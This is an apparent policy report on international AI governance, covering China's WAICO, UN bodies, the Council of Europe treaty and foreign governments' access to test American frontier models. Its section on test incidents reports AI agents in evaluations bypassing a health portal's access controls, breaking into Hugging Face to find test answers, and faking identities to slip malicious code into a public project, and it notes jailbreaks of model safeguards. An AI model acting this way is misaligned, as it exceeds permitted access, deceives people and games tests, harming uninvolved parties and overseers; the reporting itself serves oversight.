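Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Russian president Vladimir Putin supported the idea in talks with Xi Jinping in February 2026, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. No country formally announced it was joining until the signing ceremony on 16 July, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries signed at the end of July. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists all 37 signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

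| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
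| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The total has since reached 38, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. None of the 37 countries in the table belongs to the EU or the G7. Representatives of more than 100 countries attended the AI conference that opened in Shanghai the day after the ceremony, so most of the governments represented there had not signed.

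### How WAICO decides and who pays

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analysed the founding agreement article by article. Members are to build a platform that matches countries needing AI with countries that can supply it, and to help one another gain expertise. They are also to coordinate their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, encourage open-source AI and work with the UN. These provisions cover only civilian AI.

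A Council of all members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members form a quorum. Members have to seek consensus first, and if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 signatories ratified the agreement and nobody abstained, a meeting of 26 members could decide by 18 votes. China would have one vote and no veto under this rule, so the other members could in theory outvote their host.

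That safeguard depends on how many countries ratify. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and two members would then be enough for a quorum. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, and Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported that Russia's government accepted it on 18 November. These are the only two approvals confirmed so far, one short of the number needed. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement enters into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so the date probably refers to the decree.

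Once a third country ratifies, China and Russia could form a quorum by themselves. Magliveras warns that with so few members, WAICO would amount to a bilateral arrangement. The Council still has to write its rules of procedure and financial regulations, and a few early members could settle these before the other signatories have a vote.

The Council will also set each member's annual contribution. It will start from the classes that the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, uses to charge its members, and can consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, and donors may not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI company could still help fund WAICO, which connects poorer countries with AI suppliers.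 A member that objected could leave with a year's notice.

### Development aid or frontier safety?

WAICO's planned work is mostly about access to technology. SESEC lists three priorities: building expertise in developing countries, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN's work on AI. Xi has promised training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI-powered weather warning system, according to *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS.

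One of the agreement's purposes is to address AI risks collectively and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", language close to that of the Paris and New Delhi summits. But none of the functions that Magliveras describes involves testing models, collecting incident reports or agreeing on capability thresholds. In this respect WAICO resembles the American AI Exports Program much more than it resembles the institution that the Norwegian-Finnish call asked governments to explore. Both WAICO and the American programme offer technology, training and help with adoption to countries that cannot build advanced AI themselves.

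Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, writes that WAICO treats safety and governance largely as a question of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. Lack of access may well be the more immediate problem for a country without AI in its hospitals or schools, but it is a different problem from a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

WAICO could do more for frontier safety than its priorities suggest, because China, one of its members, hosts frontier developers. If the members agreed on safety tests, the Chinese government could require Chinese companies to carry them out. No signatory of the Norwegian-Finnish call has that power over frontier developers at home. Blablová cites studies which found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. Many Chinese developers also publish their models'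 weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. A company cannot recall weights once people have copied them, so tests before release would be especially valuable to WAICO's members, many of which are likely to use these models.

### A service to poorer countries or a vehicle for China?

Supporters present WAICO as an answer to an unfair distribution of power over AI. Xi called it a response to the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres told the Shanghai conference, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's government said it joined to learn from other countries' experience, build its own capacity and narrow the technological gap, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем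 Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*.

Russia has a different motive. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax that membership would help promote Russian technology and expertise in foreign markets. A country can therefore join WAICO to sell abroad, and China has far more to sell than Russia does.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, sees WAICO as a way for China to normalise its own approach to governance. In the CEIAS collection, he argues that even institutions with little formal power gain influence by training officials, setting technical standards and building lasting networks. He fears the spread of "cyber sovereignty", which in practice means deferring to state control of information, with little regard for international human rights law. WAICO's members could promote Chinese positions inside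 other forums, so the organisation would not have to replace them. Caster also thinks Serbia's signature gave WAICO early European legitimacy.

On the evidence so far, Blablová thinks WAICO mostly brings China's existing work with individual countries into one institution. She expects Chinese norms to spread through infrastructure and models rather than through written rules. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model also adopts the developer's decisions about safety and content, whether or not WAICO ever publishes a standard. She adds that rapid changes in American policy on access to models may make China look like the more predictable partner.

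Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, identifies a limit to this strategy. Open weights help Chinese models spread, but developers can't charge a lasting premium for something that anyone can download. Chinese AI companies may therefore lack the money to keep competing. Countries that rely on these companies would share that risk, although they could keep running the models they had already downloaded.

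The two accounts of WAICO can both be true, since useful aid is an effective way to gain influence. Caster himself describes China's bid for leadership as "more aspirational than impactful" for now. WAICO's technical standards will be better evidence than its founding speeches. If the Council adopts Chinese national standards with few changes, that would support Caster's account, while standards that several members helped write would support the claim that WAICO is a shared institution.

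Magliveras expects that the EU and some other Western governments will never join, if only because they already have binding rules. This is unconvincing, because nothing in the agreement as he describes it stops a member from having a strict AI law. Kenya and Brazil signed while considering bills with mandatory duties for AI providers. Distrust of China and the presence of Russia, Belarus and Iran probably deter Western governments more.

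### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN gives states a place to discuss AI, and almost all of them are already members. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, without a vote, that set the terms for two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. They assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects but do not tell governments which policies to choose. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments discuss that evidence and compare their policies, and companies, researchers and civil society also take part.

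The United States did not force a vote on the resolution but opposed the panel when its members were to be appointed. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. American diplomats argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Many American allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The United States has a veto in the Security Council but not in the General Assembly, so it could not stop the appointments.

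The Global Dialogue, a forum for discussion, held its first session in July 2026 and created no new legal duties for governments. In September, the panel produced its brief on AI safety and loss of human control, which gives governments without an AI security institute an assessment that does not come from a developer or a single powerful state. But the panel has no legal power to demand unpublished test results, so it depends on public evidence and what companies choose to share. This seriously limits what it can assess about loss of control, because much of the best evidence comes from tests inside the companies.

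Magliveras argues that the UN's efforts cannot lead to binding regulation, and wrote in August that nobody was discussing a treaty. He was right about the panel and the dialogue, but his claim about a treaty was out of date by September, when Singapore's foreign minister asked UN members to consider a framework convention on AI safeguards. That proposal is still far from being negotiated.

WAICO may give China a stronger voice at the UN. One of its functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work, and Magliveras suggests that it could take part in the Global Dialogue as an organisation, alongside its members. If the members agreed on a position beforehand, that position would have the support of about a fifth of the UN's 193 states. But members might not follow it, since Kenya and South Africa have also endorsed the more demanding Norwegian-Finnish text.

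### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI would legally bind the states that ratify it. ENSURED, a research project on global governance, describes the treaty as a product of both ambition and compromise.

The full text appears in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). States that ratify must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In particular, they have to:

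- apply principles that include transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability
- give people whose rights an AI system has significantly affected enough information to challenge its use, and an effective way to complain
- identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, and require tests before a system's first use "where appropriate"
- consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban

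The duty to require tests resembles the main request in the Norwegian-Finnish call, but the phrase "where appropriate" lets each government decide when the duty applies. The treaty sets no computing or capability threshold and creates no international inspectors. Its members would meet regularly and report on what they had done, which would put pressure on governments, but no one could fine them under the treaty.

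The treaty has wide exemptions. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That condition is important for frontier models because a government could treat a test as covered if an AI agent escaped from it and exposed personal data, as could have happened in the July incidents.

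The main compromise concerned private companies. The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. A government could therefore ratify the treaty and regulate frontier developers much more lightly than its own ministries.

The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Moldova, Georgia and the EU were among those that signed that day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. According to Magliveras, no signatory had ratified it by August 2026. The treaty takes effect more than three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. Even if five had ratified it in September 2026, it would not have taken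 effect before January 2027.

The United States signed the treaty under Joe Biden, but the signature does not commit it to the treaty's obligations. That would require ratification with the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and ratification is very unlikely under an administration that rejects global governance of AI. The United States is not solely to blame for the delay, because European governments could bring the treaty into force by themselves.

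WAICO's agreement is moving faster, with two approvals in its first four months. The comparison favors WAICO because joining it requires few domestic changes, while states ratifying the European treaty must check that their laws and institutions meet its obligations. WAICO is also easier to enter because any state can apply. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the outside states that helped negotiate the European treaty could sign it. Other countries must wait until it takes effect and then be invited with the unanimous consent of its parties.

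Schwab and colleagues report that Cameroon became an observer on the Council of Europe's AI committee in 2025, after the treaty text was final. No African country had helped negotiate that treaty. In 2026, Cameroon became a founding member of WAICO, and ten African countries attended the signing in Shanghai.

### The Hiroshima Process

The G7 set up the Hiroshima Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. The code calls for risk testing before and after release, incident reporting and the publication of information about models' capabilities and limits. The OECD added a common reporting format in 2025, and several large American developers have used it to describe their safety practices.

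The process began under Japanese leadership, but the United States belongs to the G7 and helped write the code. Although the code is voluntary and no authority checks the companies' reports, it addresses frontier developers more directly than WAICO's agreement does. Its common reporting format could also save work for governments that are now designing their own, including those behind the Paris Call.

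### Who belongs to what

Several governments have joined more than one of these groups. The table compares the Norwegian-Finnish call, WAICO, the Council of Europe treaty and Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. "Yes" under WAICO means a country has signed the agreement, and an empty cell means no confirmed membership or signature.

| Government | Norwegian-Finnish call | WAICO | Council of Europe treaty | Pax Silica |
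|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Kenya, South Africa | Yes | Yes | | |
| European Union | Yes, through the Commission's president | | Signed | Yes |
| Germany, the Netherlands | Yes | | Through the EU | Yes |
| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Yes | | | Yes |
| Canada, Iceland, Moldova, Norway | Yes | | Signed | |
| Georgia | | Yes | Signed | |
| Israel, Japan, United Kingdom, United States | | | Signed | Yes |
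| India, South Korea | | | | Yes |
| Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia | | Yes | | |

Joining one of these groups has not stopped a government from joining another, so they are not blocs in the Cold War sense. Kazakhstan has endorsed the call for binding safety measures, signed up to China's WAICO and joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group. The call gives it a voice on safety, WAICO promises training and technology, and Pax Silica brings it closer to American chips and investment.

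China belongs only to WAICO, and the United States has joined neither WAICO nor the call, so the two leading powers have no membership in common. Some other countries have signed up on both sides, despite a fairly clear division between Western governments and WAICO's members. Kazakhstan is the only confirmed member of both the Chinese-led and the American-led group, and Georgia has signed both WAICO's agreement and the European treaty.

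Countries can easily join several of these bodies because membership so far requires little of them. The call and Pax Silica's declarations are not legally binding, WAICO is not yet operating, and the European treaty has no legal force. A conflict could arise if WAICO's members agreed on technical standards that were incompatible with the American technology Pax Silica promotes. Kazakhstan would then have to support both systems or choose one.

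American export controls could force such a choice sooner. The November 2026 US rule on foreign data centres applies to operators in five countries. Three of those countries, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, have signed WAICO's agreement. Joining the Chinese-led organisation has not freed them from American licensing, because their data centres use chips designed in the United States.

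## Can other governments test American models without Washington's consent?

Any government can test an American model after its public release, within the limits the developer sets for ordinary customers. Testing before release requires the developer's cooperation, which the US government can interrupt. The US government restricted foreign access to new models in June and again in September 2026, then relented within weeks. Britain had the most to lose because its AI Security Institute, the best-funded government body of its kind, relies on voluntary agreements with American companies.

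### What a test requires

The most revealing tests need a version of the model that the public never gets. Developers surround their models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. If a tester asks a protected model to break into a network and gets a refusal, the model may lack the ability or a classifier may have blocked the request. The British institute, AISI, has developers' permission to switch the classifiers off, according to its *Incident Report*. In a July 2026 evaluation, it set AI agents a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models.

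Other tests leave the safeguards on and measure how hard they are to bypass. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), British and American government testers, private groups and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to bypass the model's safeguards before it launched in June. A government could do some of this work through an ordinary account. But Anthropic monitors its models for successful attacks and stops those attacks, so it could lock out testers who had not arranged access.

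Early access gives a developer time to fix what testers find. AISI shares its results with companies, which try to correct the problems and report back, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. If testing starts only after release, the public is exposed to such gaps until they are found and fixed.

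Testers also need computing power, skilled staff and secure premises. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and runs the model on hardware it controls or rents, so it has to set aside capacity for the tests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised US government testers a large allocation of computing power and technical staff to work alongside them. AISI has about 100 employees from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, a team that most countries could not assemble quickly.

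| What testers need | Who can withhold it | What a government can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | The developer, or the US government through a request or order | Test the public version later |
| A version without classifiers | The developer, or the US government | Test the protected version, or study open-weight models |
| Computing power | The developer, for a closed model; chip suppliers and US export officials, for a government's own machines | Rent capacity or run fewer tests |
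| Skilled staff | No one outside the country, though a developer can refuse to lend engineers | Train staff or borrow them from another institute |
| Secure premises and networks | No one outside the country | Build them, alone or with other governments |

Testing after release is already routine. AISI evaluates models before and after release and had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But governments can't rely on this fallback for models that are never released publicly. Anthropic offers Mythos, its strongest model for hacking, only to approved partners, so a government that isn't one of them can't test it. Companies are most likely to restrict the models that most need outside scrutiny.

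Open-weight models are much easier to examine. A government that has downloaded one can remove its safeguards and repeat a test as often as it likes without Washington's consent. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reports that the White House planned to review only closed models, so other countries' institutes could be especially useful for testing open-weight ones.

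### The June restrictions

The voluntary system had worked well for Britain until June. According to PoliticsHome, Britain's was the only government besides that of the United States known to have direct access to Mythos in the spring. AISI found that the model was substantially better at cyberattacks than others, and ministers used this finding in April to warn company leaders in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). Anthropic later extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026).

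Less than two weeks after that extension, the US government cut them all off. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive work, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went to the public. A British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

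A US official confirmed the order, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The article calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Earlier controls covered the chips and tools behind AI. Anthropic's summary of the order mentions no exception for allied governments.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same. Trump adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

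Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the security experts who signed an open letter to the Commerce Department made a similar point and complained that the order put defenders at a disadvantage. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the reported bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. The comparison does not rule out a worse, undiscovered bypass, and Anthropic expects people to find one eventually.

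The US government restricted the release of OpenAI's model by request rather than by order. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI confirmed the request in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and objected to the arrangement as a long-term default, partly because it kept the model from "global partners". According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but refusing would have been risky because Anthropic's models were offline under an order at the time.

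The government lifted the Anthropic controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed this and said officials had worked with the company on "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned at first only to some American organisations, while Anthropic and the government continued to discuss access for international partners. The limits on GPT-5.6 ended later.

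The settlement strengthened Washington's position as the first tester. An executive order Trump signed on 2 June had already told agencies to set up a voluntary system in which companies would give the government new models up to 30 days before wider release (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic now promised early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The White House completed its testing framework in August but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Allied governments therefore could not know how long an American review would take or what it would cover.

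It is also unclear how voluntary the system is. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases, but The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that companies need explicit government approval for the partners who get restricted models.

### Britain's institute loses and regains access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting AISI test it. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

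On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. Business Standard noted that a British official had confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The British government said publicly only that it was working closely with Washington and the companies. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

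There is therefore good evidence for the request, but not for its connection to Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* presents Anthropic's decision as compliance with the request. Anthropic has not said so, and it released the model more than three weeks before the request became public. It may have acted on an earlier request or for its own reasons.

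The senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This argument is serious because a model that can find unknown software flaws gives its users a list of ways to attack, and the model's findings could leak from each additional organisation that has an unprotected version. If American agencies test first, they can repair their own systems before more people learn about the flaws.

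However, hospitals, banks and ministries in allied countries often run the same software, and they remain exposed while the Americans make repairs. A delay in British testing could also delay warnings like the one ministers sent to businesses in April. Washington could reduce this risk by sharing urgent findings with allies before it shares the model.

The same official described the request as standing policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. That seems to conflict with AISI's early access to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had gone first each time. A rule that only set the order of testing could leave Britain time to test before release, but only if the American review ended early enough. If US agencies used the full 30 days in the executive order and the company then launched on schedule, AISI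 would have no time.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Neither Trump's spokespeople nor the companies immediately confirmed this to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit described this as a reversal of US policy and said Narayan credited King Charles's AI meeting with helping to secure it.

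Narayan's statement is the best official evidence that Britain has access again, but the only model he named came from Google, while the September request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was confident Britain would be able to test the latest models.

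### When tests reach outside systems

While governments were negotiating over access, several tests went wrong and affected uninvolved people. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government health portal in June was looking for statistics when it bypassed the portal's access controls. It read non-public files and wrote others onto an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. OpenAI said the agent was taking part in an internal evaluation and took actions the company did not intend. Neither the company nor the Australian government found evidence that it had reached patient records.

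OpenAI's delay in reporting the intrusion caused as much anger as the intrusion itself. The company learned of the incident in August but did not tell Australia until 10 September. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed his "extreme concern" to Sam Altman and disclosed the breach while attending the UN General Assembly. Australian investigators were also checking whether the agent had entered three other government websites.

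The July break-in at Hugging Face also happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both made less likely to refuse requests, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The models apparently inferred that the platform might hold answers to the test.

AISI's own incident came later that month. Staff had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On 28 July, a security alert led them to an agent that had tried to put malicious code into a public software project. The agent had created false identities to persuade a real maintainer to accept the code, but a human reviewer refused. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence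 of real-world harm.

AISI stresses that the agents did not escape from a sealed environment, since its staff had deliberately left the internet open. It also says it can't yet be sure when the agent understood that its targets were real. These qualifications make the incident weaker evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, but it remains just as important for testers because the same open access and missing safeguards were common in frontier evaluations.

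Testing thus became a foreign policy problem. A company can run an experiment in one country and breach a ministry's systems in another, and the affected government may learn of it months later. A government institute can cause similar harm, which would be more awkward because the state would be responsible. The incidents also give Washington a better reason to ask how foreign institutes handle unprotected models, although the reasons reported for the September request concerned American systems. AISI has since begun tightening internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

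After the Hugging Face incident, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what reporting requirements applied (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Her questions concern developers' internal tests, which a government institute may never see even when it has early access to the finished model.

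### The international network of institutes

Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which chaired it. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, and the United States remained a member.

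The new name dropped the word "safety", as the American institute had already done when the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Trump. CAISI continued testing models, and in May 2026 it expanded its agreements with developers to evaluate them before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

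The network's members have learned mainly about testing methods from their joint exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean experts examined Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Members then tested two open-weight models in ten languages. The safeguards were often somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and the testers concluded that people still needed to check the grades that AI systems gave the answers. A third exercise tested AI agents for risks including fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

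These results are useful to a country such as Kenya, whose citizens may use models in languages that American testers overlook. But the network has no right to demand unreleased models. The closest precedent for shared early testing is bilateral. According to AISI, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published their evaluation in November 2024.

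The network could still help when only one member has access to a model. If institutes agree on methods, Australia can make some use of an American or British result without repeating the test. But the testing government must share its results and explain how it got them, which is hard to do under a secret American framework.

### Ways to secure access

A legal right to test would be the most direct remedy. In the House of Lords debate on 16 June, one member said that AISI had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards before launch, including some that could reveal instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The member asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent launches. The minister neither confirmed nor disputed the finding, and said that regulators in each sector were best placed to manage the risks. Anthropic says no tester had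 found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but testers could still have found narrower failures.

Such a law would let Britain stop a launch in its own market, but it would not guarantee AISI access to the model. If British law required early testing and American law prohibited it, the developer could comply with both only by keeping the model out of Britain. The requirement would have even less effect on a model like Mythos 5.1, which had no customers outside the United States. The EU's AI Office, which has legal power to evaluate models on the European market, faces the same obstacle. A statutory right is most useful when the developer is reluctant and Washington is indifferent, because the developer must then choose between cooperating and losing customers.

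Several governments could set up a shared testing centre, pooling expensive computers, specialist staff and secure networks so that smaller countries would not each need a complete institute. One well-protected site might also worry American officials less than ten separate ones. Winter-Levy describes proposals for middle powers to pool resources to build models, and a shared testing centre would cost far less than that. Its staff could start with open-weight and publicly released models, which they could test without anyone's permission. To test unreleased American models, the centre would need the same consent as AISI does, and a single refusal would shut out every member.

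Agreements with developers have given governments the most access so far, including for nearly all of AISI's early tests. Governments could make these agreements more specific by setting a minimum testing period, listing the classifiers that testers may switch off, and setting a deadline for telling a country that an agent has entered its systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have reason to accept clearer terms, since both objected to the improvised American restrictions in June. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. But no contract can override an American export order, and a company that depends on Washington's goodwill may also comply with its informal requests.

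A government that wants dependable early access therefore needs an agreement with Washington as well. The agreement could let American agencies test first but guarantee allies a set number of days before release and immediate warnings about flaws in shared software. In return, allied institutes could accept common security rules for unprotected models. Some analysts think countries important to the chip supply chain could bargain for such guarantees. Britain's October arrangement may contain similar terms, but neither government has published any.

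Britain could also make a loss of access easier to notice. Its government does not regularly report which models AISI is testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It could publish a short notice whenever a developer released a major model without British testing. Such a notice would let other governments and customers know that they were relying on American tests alone, without revealing anything about the model's weaknesses.

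## Can a coalition change what American AI developers do?

Governments outside the United States can change some of what American developers do, mainly by setting conditions for selling in their markets. In the clearest case so far, Anthropic decided to watermark its models' text worldwide to comply with EU law. No comparable public evidence yet shows that the EU's safety rules have changed a frontier model. A coalition that pushed harder would have to withstand American tariffs and keep its members from leaving.

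### Conditions for selling

A market-access condition works if a developer would rather meet it than lose that market's customers. The EU has had one for frontier models since August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to restrict their sale.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want a larger group of countries to do something similar. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of their October commentary, the group would make access to its members' combined markets conditional on mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent audits. They suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states could apply this pressure. They also want the countries to share testing facilities, monitor incidents together and bring a joint agenda to the Geneva summit.

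Independent audits would go further than the EU's AI Act, which leaves most of the testing to the developer. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, suggests that outside testing could have more force than the Act's requirements, particularly when competition pushes companies to release models quickly.

A coalition has more bargaining power than one small country because a developer could easily give up the small country's customers but not those of a dozen large economies. That power depends on the profit the coalition's customers bring in. Most users of the leading American AI platforms live abroad, but many of them may pay little or nothing.

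It also depends on countries that have shown little interest in such a rule. Of the countries LaForge and Orr name, only South Africa and some EU members signed the September call for control, though signing it was a much smaller commitment than promising to restrict sales would be.

The condition would not apply to models that a developer uses only inside the company or sells only to Americans, or to open-weight models that people download without buying anything. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a possible future in which open-source developers release models more responsibly because they care about their reputation and market access, and Europe shapes their release practices through trade.

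### Public contracts and liability

Governments also buy AI, and they can require safety tests in their own contracts without regulating anyone else's purchases. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that middle powers make binding, reciprocal arrangements for public procurement. If ten governments accepted the same test report, a developer could qualify for contracts with all ten by passing one set of tests.

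The Brookings article argues that middle powers should preserve a choice between American and Chinese technology without trying to become self-sufficient, pool only what requires scale, and concentrate on AI for industry and regulated sectors. This is a more modest aim than changing how American companies train their models. Procurement suits it because hospitals and ministries already have to justify what they buy. But procurement has limited influence over frontier developers, because a company can give government customers a well-tested version and sell everyone else a different one.

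Courts impose liability after someone has suffered harm, for example from an AI agent's cyberattack. Better paperwork for one market would not reduce the damages a developer might owe, because the amount would depend on the harm.

Such a case would be hard to win because victims would have to show which model caused the damage and what the developer did wrong, and the company would hold most of the evidence. Victims who won would still have to collect the money. A court can seize assets the developer has in that court's country, but if there are none, the victims may need an American court to enforce the judgment. Clearer liability rules, which the Paris Call's signatories have promised, could help with these problems.

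### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

American developers depend on hardware that the United States cannot make alone. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory in AI chips, and Japanese companies supply many of the specialised materials. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips, while the United States leads in chip design and design software (Atlas Institute, 2025). Replacing any of these suppliers would be slow and expensive, and a single chip factory often costs more than $10 billion.

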